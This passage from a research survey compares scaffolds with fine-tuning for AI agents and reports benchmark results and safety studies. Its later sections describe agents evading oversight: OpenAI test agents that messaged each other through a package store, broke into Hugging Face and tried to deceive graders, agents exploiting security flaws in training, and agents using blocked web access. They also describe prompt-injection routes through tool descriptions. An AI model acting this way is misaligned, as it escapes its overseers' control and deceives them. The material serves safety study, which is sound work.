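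The changing advice accounts for only part of the gain. Before reinforcement learning, PATS fine-tunes the model on examples of how to use advice. For a smaller model, GRPO alone gave 67.9%, this fine-tuning followed by practice without advice gave 73.6%, and the full method gave 80.7%. The gain also depended on revising the advice, since a version that could only add and cut advice scored 68.1%.

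Zhong and colleagues' SkillScaffold decides separately for each task whether advice would help. The model first attempts the task several times without advice, then writes several candidate pieces of advice based on those attempts. To evaluate a piece of advice s, the system computes, for each recorded attempt τ,

d(s, τ) = ℓ(s; τ) − ℓ(∅; τ)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the model assigns to the attempt, either with the advice in its context or without any. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the estimated usefulness of the advice is

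U(s) = ½ · (average d over successes − average d over failures)

Suppose the advice raises the average log probability of the successful attempts by 0.10 and lowers that of the failed ones by 0.06. Then U is 0.08. The model makes further attempts with the highest-scoring advice, but only if its U is positive. Calculating U requires no new attempts in the environment. Testing the advice with new attempts would be slow and often misleading. Even with eight trial runs per condition, two independent estimates for the same advice differed 16% of the time on whether it helped or hurt.

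After training, SkillScaffold also works without advice. It scored 94.8% on ALFWorld, against 85.6% for GRPO. When the system always used the highest-scoring advice, even if U was negative, the score was 85.8%, so bad advice cancelled almost all of the gain over GRPO. When the model learned to write advice but never practised with it, the score was 90.3%.

Zhong and colleagues also tracked tasks on which advice had helped early in training. By the end of training, the model's success on them without advice had risen by 29.6 points. They take this as evidence that the model absorbed the advice, but practice without advice would also have improved its results, and they report no comparison with it.

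Both methods remove guidance but keep enforcement. If a developer trained a coding agent with the commit check in place and then removed the check, the agent would have only a habit of testing before it commits, and untested commits would be possible again.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

In SIA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the complete record of another agent's runs and decides whether to rewrite that agent's scaffold or train its model, gpt-oss-120b. In all three tasks that Hebbar and colleagues report, Claude first revised the scaffold until progress stalled, then trained the model.

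| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a GPU program, in microseconds | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Reconstructing gene-activity data, score from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Changes to the scaffold produced most of the improvement on the criminal-charge and gene-data tasks, while training the weights produced nearly all of it on the GPU program. The scaffold changes were mostly sound software engineering, such as better parsing of answers and automatic collection of error messages. After training, the model wrote GPU code suited to the specific chip, which it had not done in any of the scaffolds.

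Hebbar and colleagues' gene-data result contradicts their conclusion that training instils knowledge that "no scaffold edit reaches". The improvement came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since gene counts can't be fractional or negative. Anyone could have added those lines to the scaffold, but the search over scaffolds hadn't found them.

The charge-classification result is also uncertain because the training reward, as the paper describes it, was calculated by running the model's programs on the test cases. Some of the rise to 70.1% may therefore come from fitting the test. Hebbar and colleagues raise the related concern that the scaffold and the weights adapt to the same scoring program and to each other, so the pair may score well and then fail when either one changes.

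SIA has no version that trains the weights without first improving the scaffold. *JoMoHa* (2026) tests weight training alone on ALFWorld. Changing only the scaffold gave 80.5%, changing only the weights gave 89.5%, and learning both together gave 97.0%. Training the weights helped more than changing the scaffold there, but it did not make the scaffold redundant.

Fine-tuning and scaffold changes are hard to combine because each can undo the benefit of the other. *Co-Harness* (2026) notes that new weights change which scaffold edits are worth making, so it alternates, improving one while holding the other fixed. *VACE* (2026) also alternates, and keeps a scaffold revision only if it passes a validation test. According to *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a weaker model trained to imitate a stronger model's complete runs can work less well with a scaffold developed for the weaker model.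 Correcting the weaker model at individual points in its own runs avoids this.

### The argument that scaffolded agency is safer

Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, argued that it matters for safety where an agent's ability to pursue goals comes from. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model trained only to predict text is not itself an agent. If a system built from it pursues goals, these come from a character the model is imitating, from further training that selects for results, or from goals and plans that the scaffold sets out explicitly.
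2. If they come from training, nobody can be sure what goals the model has acquired.
3. If they come from the scaffold, goals and plans pass between model calls as ordinary text, which people can read and change.
4. This text is a good guide to what the system will do, because the individual model calls that produce it are much less like agents than the whole system is.
5. Scaffolded agents could perform well enough for developers to agree not to train models to pursue goals.

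Cotton-Barratt concluded that developers should supply agency through scaffolds and use fine-tuning for qualities such as honesty. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* makes a similar case for agents whose parts perform tasks people can understand and exchange information in a form people can read.

The starting point no longer describes current models. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on long agent tasks, and the fine-tuned models in the DCAS study learned from recorded agent runs. Such models do much of the planning themselves, and a capable one needs only a scaffold as small as mini-swe-agent to work as an agent. Training and scaffolding are also hard to separate as sources of agency, because a model keeps habits it learned from the scaffold used in training.

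DeepSeek's experience supports the concern about training. Its developers didn't ask for agents that exploit security flaws, but agents rewarded for results tried to exploit them anyway. This is evidence of unintended behaviour during training, which is a weaker finding than hidden long-term goals would be.

People can still read the plans a trained agent writes, but they have less reason to trust them. Cotton-Barratt anticipated that a system with trained goals might have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts. A participant in the online discussion *agi with rl is bad news for safety* argues that rewarding only the final result favours any text that helps to achieve it, whether or not the text reflects how the model reached its answer. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and the same discussion links to an essay arguing that the case for unfaithful reasoning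 is overstated.

PATS and SkillScaffold also do the opposite of what Cotton-Barratt recommended. They take advice that anyone can read and train it into the model's weights, where nobody can read it. Developers have a practical reason to do this, because a model that needs no advice uses fewer tokens.

Developers who agreed not to train models for agency would now give up considerable performance. In JoMoHa's test, a developer who changed only the scaffold would have scored 16.5 percentage points lower than one who also trained the model. Scaffolds may still remain important. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) expects that people will soon interact mainly with what are now called scaffolds, and recalls that many had believed larger models would make work on scaffolds obsolete.

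Even so, Cotton-Barratt's argument requires scaffolds that people can understand. The essay warned against intensive automated search for the scaffold that performs best on a fixed task, because the search could favour goal-seeking that isn't visible in the text. SIA repeatedly rewrites a scaffold against one scoring program, which resembles that kind of search.

The argument for using scaffolds as a source of transparent goals is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023, but the argument for using them to impose limits still stands, because a hard constraint applies regardless of where an agent's goals come from.

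## How much the scaffold changes what the same model does

Researchers measure how much a scaffold contributes to an agent's results by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. In these experiments, scores have differed by almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. Starace pre-registered the study, which means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting any data. The scaffolds were:

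- ReAct, the ordinary agent loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model call writes a plan, others carry it out with tools, and another accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner-then-Executor, in which the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, excluding runs that ended because of a particular software fault.

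| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Level 2: ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
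| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap was 28 points, for Opus on Level 2. Starace had made four predictions:

1. At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1. This was correct, since Haiku's gap was 25 points.
2. The most capable models would have smaller gaps. Among the Claude models this held on Level 1, where the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points. It failed on Level 2, where they were 26, 22 and 28.
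3. Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. On Level 2 it did so for the Claude models, by 19 to 28 points, but the gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Sonnet also improved on Level 1.
4. Planner-then-Executor would have an advantage on questions with attached documents. It had no clear advantage for any model once Starace excluded the faulty runs, although only 16 questions had such documents.

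Starace concludes that the gap between what a model can do and what a scaffold gets out of it "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". The evidence for this is weaker than the 28-point figure makes it look.

One reason is the software fault, which ended 314 runs of the Claude models, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. Opus's gap on Level 2 is 14 points if these runs count as wrong answers, and about 31 if they would all have succeeded. Leaving them out gives 28 points, but this assumes that they would have gone as well as the rest. The fault occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the context to save space. This happens in long runs, so the questions were probably harder than average, and the true gap is likely to be below 28 points.

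The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that only the two scaffolds with a planner allow a clean comparison of structure. Between those two, the gap on Level 2 was 1 point for Opus and 26 for Haiku. So with the same tools, the weakest model was the most sensitive to the scaffold, much as Starace had originally predicted. The pattern isn't smooth, however, because Gemini's gap was 11 points and Sonnet's only 3.

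The scaffolds also changed how the models worked. On Level 2, agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in Planner-then-Executor. When a tool returned an error, agents still reached the right answer in 38%, 57% and 51% of attempts, respectively. Starace suggests that a rater may catch the failed step or that the agent may still be able to follow a written plan after it, but didn't test either explanation. The difference in tools could also explain these results.

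### Changing the scaffold compared with repeating the run

A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so a difference between single runs in two scaffolds may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) addressed this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified.

Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks (the median over all pairs of runs). Repeating a run with the same scaffold and model altered the same share, and changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

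A few combinations of model and scaffold did make a difference. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches the limit, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended when a response reached the limit, and 33 of them failed. Yet on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A developer therefore can't assume that the best scaffold for one model will suit another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found signs that the scaffold's effect on how well agents follow banking rules also depends on the model.

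Cost varied more than success between scaffolds. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest. A scaffold with a small prompt can still be expensive, because the model may take more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps per task, than in Claude Code, where it took 104.

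These gaps are probably smaller than GAIA's because all three products let the model do much the same things, and developers have worked on this type of task for years. Even when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools or its shell, the number of hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one.

### Different ways of reaching an answer

A score can also hide changes in how an agent works. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues studied this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), using a corrected version of CORE-Bench. In each of the benchmark's 39 tasks, an agent has to run the code of a published paper and report one of its results. They used three general coding scaffolds and CORE-Agent, which is built on an open-source agent library from Hugging Face.

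| Model | Scaffold from the model's developer | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4, by as much as 44 points, and the best for Opus 4.6. Some runs used different reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in Codex and CORE-Agent.

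Many of the questions concerned a figure in the paper. An agent can read the answer off an image of the figure or get the underlying numbers from the code. GPT-5.4 read images in 56% of its runs in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex. Opus 4.5 did so in 62% of its runs in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code. Reading an image worked 93% of the time if the paper's code had run properly, but 47% if the agent had abandoned the original code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to such fallbacks.

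The scaffold also affected how agents handled broken code. Agents in Codex tried to fix the specific fault 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. These direct fixes succeeded in 95% of cases, while rewriting the program from scratch succeeded in 68%. The difference in success rates was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches. It may still overstate the benefit of direct fixes, because an agent may resort to a rewrite only when the fault is hard to fix.

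In one task, running the agents in CORE-Agent broke the links to the data. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 repaired the links, ran the code and got the right answer.

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, or 31%. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Some outcomes would probably also have differed if the same scaffold had been run twice, though 31% is well above the 13% that Liu and Han measured on their hard coding tasks. When agents failed in OpenCode, they mostly ran out of time on repeated repairs, could not install the required software or gave up, whereas in CORE-Agent they most often computed or reported the wrong quantity.

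### When more structure hurts

Developers often add components to a scaffold without checking how they work together. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components, each a block of text in the prompt: planning, tool use, memory, a format for reasoning, and reflection after each step.

For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the best set of components depended on the task. On HotpotQA, tool use alone scored 0.233, averaged over ten repetitions, while all five components together scored 0.177. (The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1.) On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the best combination was tool use, the reasoning format and reflection, which got 43% correct, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tool use alone.

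Liu hypothesizes that the components compete for the model's attention within the context. To rule out prompt length as the cause, Liu replaced components with meaningless text of the same length, and the resulting prompts scored about 0.03. But prompts without tool instructions also scored close to zero, so the missing instructions probably explain this result. A better test would have added meaningless text to a prompt that kept the tool instructions.

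The penalty shrank with more capable models. The best combination beat the full set by 19% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but by almost nothing with Claude Haiku 4.5. The 19% comes from a single run and could be due to chance, especially since Liu picked the best of many combinations after seeing the results. The agents also had only four steps per question, so planning and memory had little room to help.

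A full-featured scaffold can hurt a strong model's performance too. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office and data tasks and varied how much they had to read. With about 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% of the tasks in a plain ReAct loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework. The difference is only five or six tasks out of 75, but the records of the runs suggest a cause. The framework encouraged the model to delegate work to subagents, which are separate model calls with their own contexts. In some tasks the model started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and eventually made up some of the details.

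The model did better when it could write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, which kept intermediate results out of the context. It solved 40.0% of the tasks this way, or 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of this feature. The effects of other features depended on the model. A memory tool raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 44.0% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%.

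Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, also found that the type of structure matters more than the amount. They added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested two models on ProgramBench, where an agent must recreate an entire program from scratch.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
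| Subagents for this task, such as one that compares the two programs' behaviour | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the context | −4.9 | −3.9 |

General-purpose subagents, such as one for "architecture design", also lowered the scores. Hu and colleagues think the subagents produced work that didn't match the task's detailed requirements, and that compression removed information the agent still needed. But compression cut prompt tokens by 54% and 77%, so a developer might accept the lower scores to save money.

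### Whether better models need less scaffolding

If a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should help less as models improve. Hu and colleagues tested this by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead was largest for those of intermediate strength and only 0.6 points for the strongest.

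ProgramBench showed the opposite pattern. Only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models couldn't use the extra features, and that bug fixing follows a familiar routine that developers may have trained their models to follow. Hu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in all ten models, which may have made a scaffold's planning features more useful.

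Rodionov's October 2026 study found that a script for resetting games improved results on ARC-AGI-3. It also compared a general agent with one built for that benchmark. The specialised scaffold organised the agent's records by level and attempt, required it to keep a written account of how the game works, and managed the resets. It supplied no additional facts about the games. The score, out of 100, combines the levels completed with how few actions the agent needed.

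| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Difference in points | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 53.2 | 18 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 71.1 | 19 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 77.3 | 92.2 | 15 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 91.0 | 97.9 | 7 | 76% |

The specialised scaffold's advantage in points shrank as the model improved, but the general agent was also closer to the maximum, so there was less to gain. The advantage grew as a share of the points the general agent still missed. The specialised agent always used more computation, though the extra computation fell from about 350% to 46%. As with the reset script, Rodionov can't separate the effect of this extra computation from the effect of using the available information more reliably.

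Differences in percentage points can mislead about a scaffold's effect. Suppose a scaffold always doubles the odds of success, p/(1 − p). A weak model then improves from 2% to 4%, a middling one from 50% to 67% and a strong one from 95% to 97%. The middling model gains the most points, even though the scaffold has the same effect on the odds for all three.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, found such distortions when they tested five scaffolds with four small models. One scaffold required a response format that none of the models could handle, so its scores stayed near the bottom while the others' scores rose. This made the spread between scaffolds seem to grow with model size. With the largest model, the two best scaffolds both got full marks on 8 of the 18 tasks, which made the gap between them seem to shrink. Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't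 settle whether the scaffold's effect grows or shrinks with model size.

The evidence as a whole fits the claim that a particular aid loses value once models can do the task well without it, but it doesn't support a general rule that better models need less scaffolding. Scaffolds made almost no difference to Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, while a specialised scaffold still helped GPT-5.6-sol on ARC-AGI-3. As models improve, developers give them harder tasks, for which new aids may be useful. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that an agent will need some scaffold whenever a task is too long for the model's context.

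### Supplying an ability and imposing a limit

This dispute concerns structure that helps a model do something it can't yet do reliably, such as planning or navigating a large repository. Other structure stops an agent from doing something it can do, and the reason for that restriction remains as models become more capable.

In two experiments, a better model would not have made restrictions on web access unnecessary. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had access to the web, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix for the bug from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access. More capable models would presumably find the fix at least as easily. Rodionov had turned off web search in Codex but overlooked a second search tool, which agents tried to use in 15 of 8,424 runs.

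Developers can't always tell from the code which of the two kinds of structure they are looking at. Wang and Huang's scaffold, Mingbird, blocks a tool call that repeats an earlier one. This rule is a hard constraint in form, but its purpose is to help a weak model that would otherwise get stuck, and a model that doesn't repeat itself could do without it. When the rule was removed, a model with 0.75 billion parameters scored 0.41 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended 8 of the 18 tasks with none of the required files.

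The check that blocks untested commits can serve both purposes. If a better model nearly always runs the tests anyway, removing the check will hardly change its benchmark score, and the score won't reveal the rare run in which the model commits untested code.

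## Whether scaffolds make agents safer

A developer can't tell from task scores whether a scaffold makes an agent less likely to do harm. Researchers have argued about how scaffolds affect safety since the first scaffolded agents appeared in 2023, and several of them measured it in 2026. A scaffold built to restrict an agent can make it much safer. Scaffolds built for other purposes have sometimes raised safety scores and sometimes lowered them, and the same scaffold can improve one model's score while lowering another's.

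### Readable text and testable limits

Cotton-Barratt's argument for putting goals in the scaffold relied on people being able to read the text passed between model calls. Fowler (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs*, calls this readability an "obvious safety boon" and credits the point to Colognese and to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argued that a developer can tell such an agent what to do in words instead of using a numerical reward. In one experiment, a program trained to steer a racing boat earned points for passing targets, and it learned to circle the same few targets instead of finishing the race. A developer could simply tell a capable language agent to win the race. This advantage has shrunk since 2023 because developers now train the models inside agents with reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards.

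The other argument in favour is that people can inspect and test a scaffold's limits. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, points out that companies have managed large teams of human engineers for decades with access controls, network rules and coding conventions that software enforces. A type checker, for example, rejects code in which a value is not of the declared kind. A developer can read such a rule, try to get around it, and try again after every change. The HEXIS compiler can check a state graph before any agent runs. But a developer can examine a habit that training has put into the weights only by sampling the model's behaviour.

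Some evidence suggests that readable text helps in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test left each other messages in a store of software packages, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned on such monitoring for that test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI reached both conclusions after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

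### New ways to fail

Readable text helps only if it contains the information that matters. Colognese, cited by Fowler, lists three ways it might not: an agent might pass information outside the intended channels, compress it until people can't follow it, or hide it deliberately. The agents' messages in the package store are a real case of the first.

Fowler himself worries that text may mean something different to a model than to a reader, even if nothing pushes the model to hide anything. Researchers had found "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3-family models behave unpredictably. Malicious text in the training data might also link a harmless phrase to harmful behaviour. Fowler imagines a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy that leads a system to act like Machiavelli. He admits it is unclear how serious the problem is, and the essay's evidence comes from individual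 models, not scaffolded ones.

Plain instructions can also be ambiguous. Fowler repeats one user's account of AutoGPT, an early agent. The user had asked it only to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, but it also tried to report them to the British tax authority.

Fowler also argues that a separate module holding the agent's goals is easy to monitor but also easy for the agent to edit, since rewriting a prompt takes far less skill than changing weights in a useful way. Fowler's last argument is that when programmers share scaffolds openly, they tend to copy the ones that work best, for instance at making money, whether or not those are safe. Both arguments were speculative in 2023.

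Every part of a scaffold also gives attackers something to target, and Gertler and colleagues locate much of an agent's attack surface in the scaffold. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which many scaffolds treat as trusted. In a "rug pull", a tool's owner changes it after the developer has vetted it, and the scaffold still treats it as trusted. Gertler and colleagues also describe a reported flaw in a connection between the code editor Cursor and a database service. Text submitted by outside users passed through the same workflow as trusted commands, so it could take effect with the agent's authority over the database, which a bare model would not have.

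A scaffold can also lead a model to misbehave even when there is no attacker. In Unfinished-Bench, for example, agents broke rules more often when the scaffold kept sending them back to work.

### Safety scores inside three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. Six models, in their versions of February 2026, answered questions directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis in advance. The scaffolds were:

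- **ReAct:** the ordinary agent loop, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** the model answers, a second call criticises the answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the model may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** one call splits the question into smaller ones, separate "worker" calls answer these, and a final call combines their answers.

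On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The changes under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within the two-percentage-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14, though its effect varied greatly between benchmarks.

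| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Direct answers | Change in map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | Answering correctly instead of relying on a stereotype | 90.8% | About −8 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Not siding with the user's stated opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 points |

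Even the higher score on refusals is not clearly an improvement. In map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2%, down from 94.4%.

The average change in the multi-agent scaffold was small, but accuracy dropped sharply on some BBQ questions. With the critic, it fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose accompanying passage contains the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage leaves the answer open.

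A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of a review matters more than the additional calls. Gringras used chains of four calls that differed only in how aggressively they told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. The most aggressive version lowered it in all six, from 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. When the passage contained the answer, the models still answered "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. But an aggressive search for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points, so adding a safety reviewer can improve one kind of answer and damage another.

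### How map-reduce lost the answer options

TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the choices when it split a question. In a sample of runs, Gringras found the answer options in the input to 75 of the 150 calls that split a question, but in the input to only 8 of the 423 worker calls. Nearly all the workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call, which had the options, had to match their answers to one of them.

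Suppose a passage mentions two people but doesn't reveal which of them stole a wallet, and one of the answer options is "cannot be determined". In a map-reduce scaffold, a worker that is asked only what makes each person suspicious may write a case against one of them, and the final call may then choose that person. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% with map-reduce.

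To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and told it to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA under each condition.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
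| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%, though the new instruction may have contributed. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown. Formatting also lowered Opus's safety score. Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, the scoring program couldn't read 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers, compared with 0.3% of its direct answers, and it counted unreadable answers as unsafe.

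Most of the measured drop therefore reflects missing information, not a greater willingness by the model to do harm. Users would still receive the worse answers. The drop also shows how a scaffold can lose part of a task without anyone noticing. Gringras recommends that auditors check which safety-critical instructions reach the workers. In the recorded runs, wording from the system prompt did reach every worker.

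The format of a question affects safety scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment that asked the same questions in two formats, models resisted flattering the user in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

### Why models moved in opposite directions

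Sycophancy changed by 0.4 points on average because large changes cancelled out. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The most likely explanation is again what the workers receive. In these questions, a user describes themselves, including their political views, and then asks for an opinion. A worker can adapt its answer to what the user wants to hear only if the smaller questions repeat those views. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases and Llama 4 in 25.8%.

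| Model | Resisted, direct | Resisted in map-reduce, views left out | Resisted in map-reduce, views repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Llama 4 seems to have improved because the scaffold often didn't pass the user's views to its workers. Opus did about as well as before when it left the views out, and much worse when it repeated them.

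Models may repeat a user's views mainly on questions where they are already likely to agree, which would produce the same pattern. Gringras partly addressed this by comparing each model's direct and map-reduce answers to the same question. Sycophancy rose by 6.2 points when the model had repeated the views and fell by 4.3 when it hadn't. But Gringras found this difference only after seeing the data, and the final call always received the full question, including the user's views. DeepSeek V3.2 repeated the views most often, in 58.0% of cases, yet lost only 4.2 points. Llama 4 also started so low that it had little room to get worse.

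Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points. A more important limitation is that, even in ReAct, the agents could only calculate, take notes and search their own prompt. The two-point result is therefore weak evidence about agents that can send emails or delete files.

### What a bare model's answers predict about an agent

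Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of possible answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests can't show how an agent built on the same model will behave. Anyone who draws that conclusion assumes that the answers carry over from the bare model to the agent, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call "scaffold-generalization". They give four reasons to doubt it:

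- **Inputs.** A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue. An agent receives a long stream of files and messages and has to notice the issue itself.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire offers a few answers. An agent combines many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts over many steps.
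- **Internal processing.** The scaffold gives an agent memory and prompts it to plan, both of which can change what it does.

One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. A questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would come across the same fact in a colleague's email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a deployment guide, and nobody would ask it about copying itself.

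Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also doubt that the answers are reliable. Models often change their answers when a question's wording changes slightly. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one is a wrong prediction.

As evidence, they cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and accept that questionnaires may be valid for models that people use only in chat.

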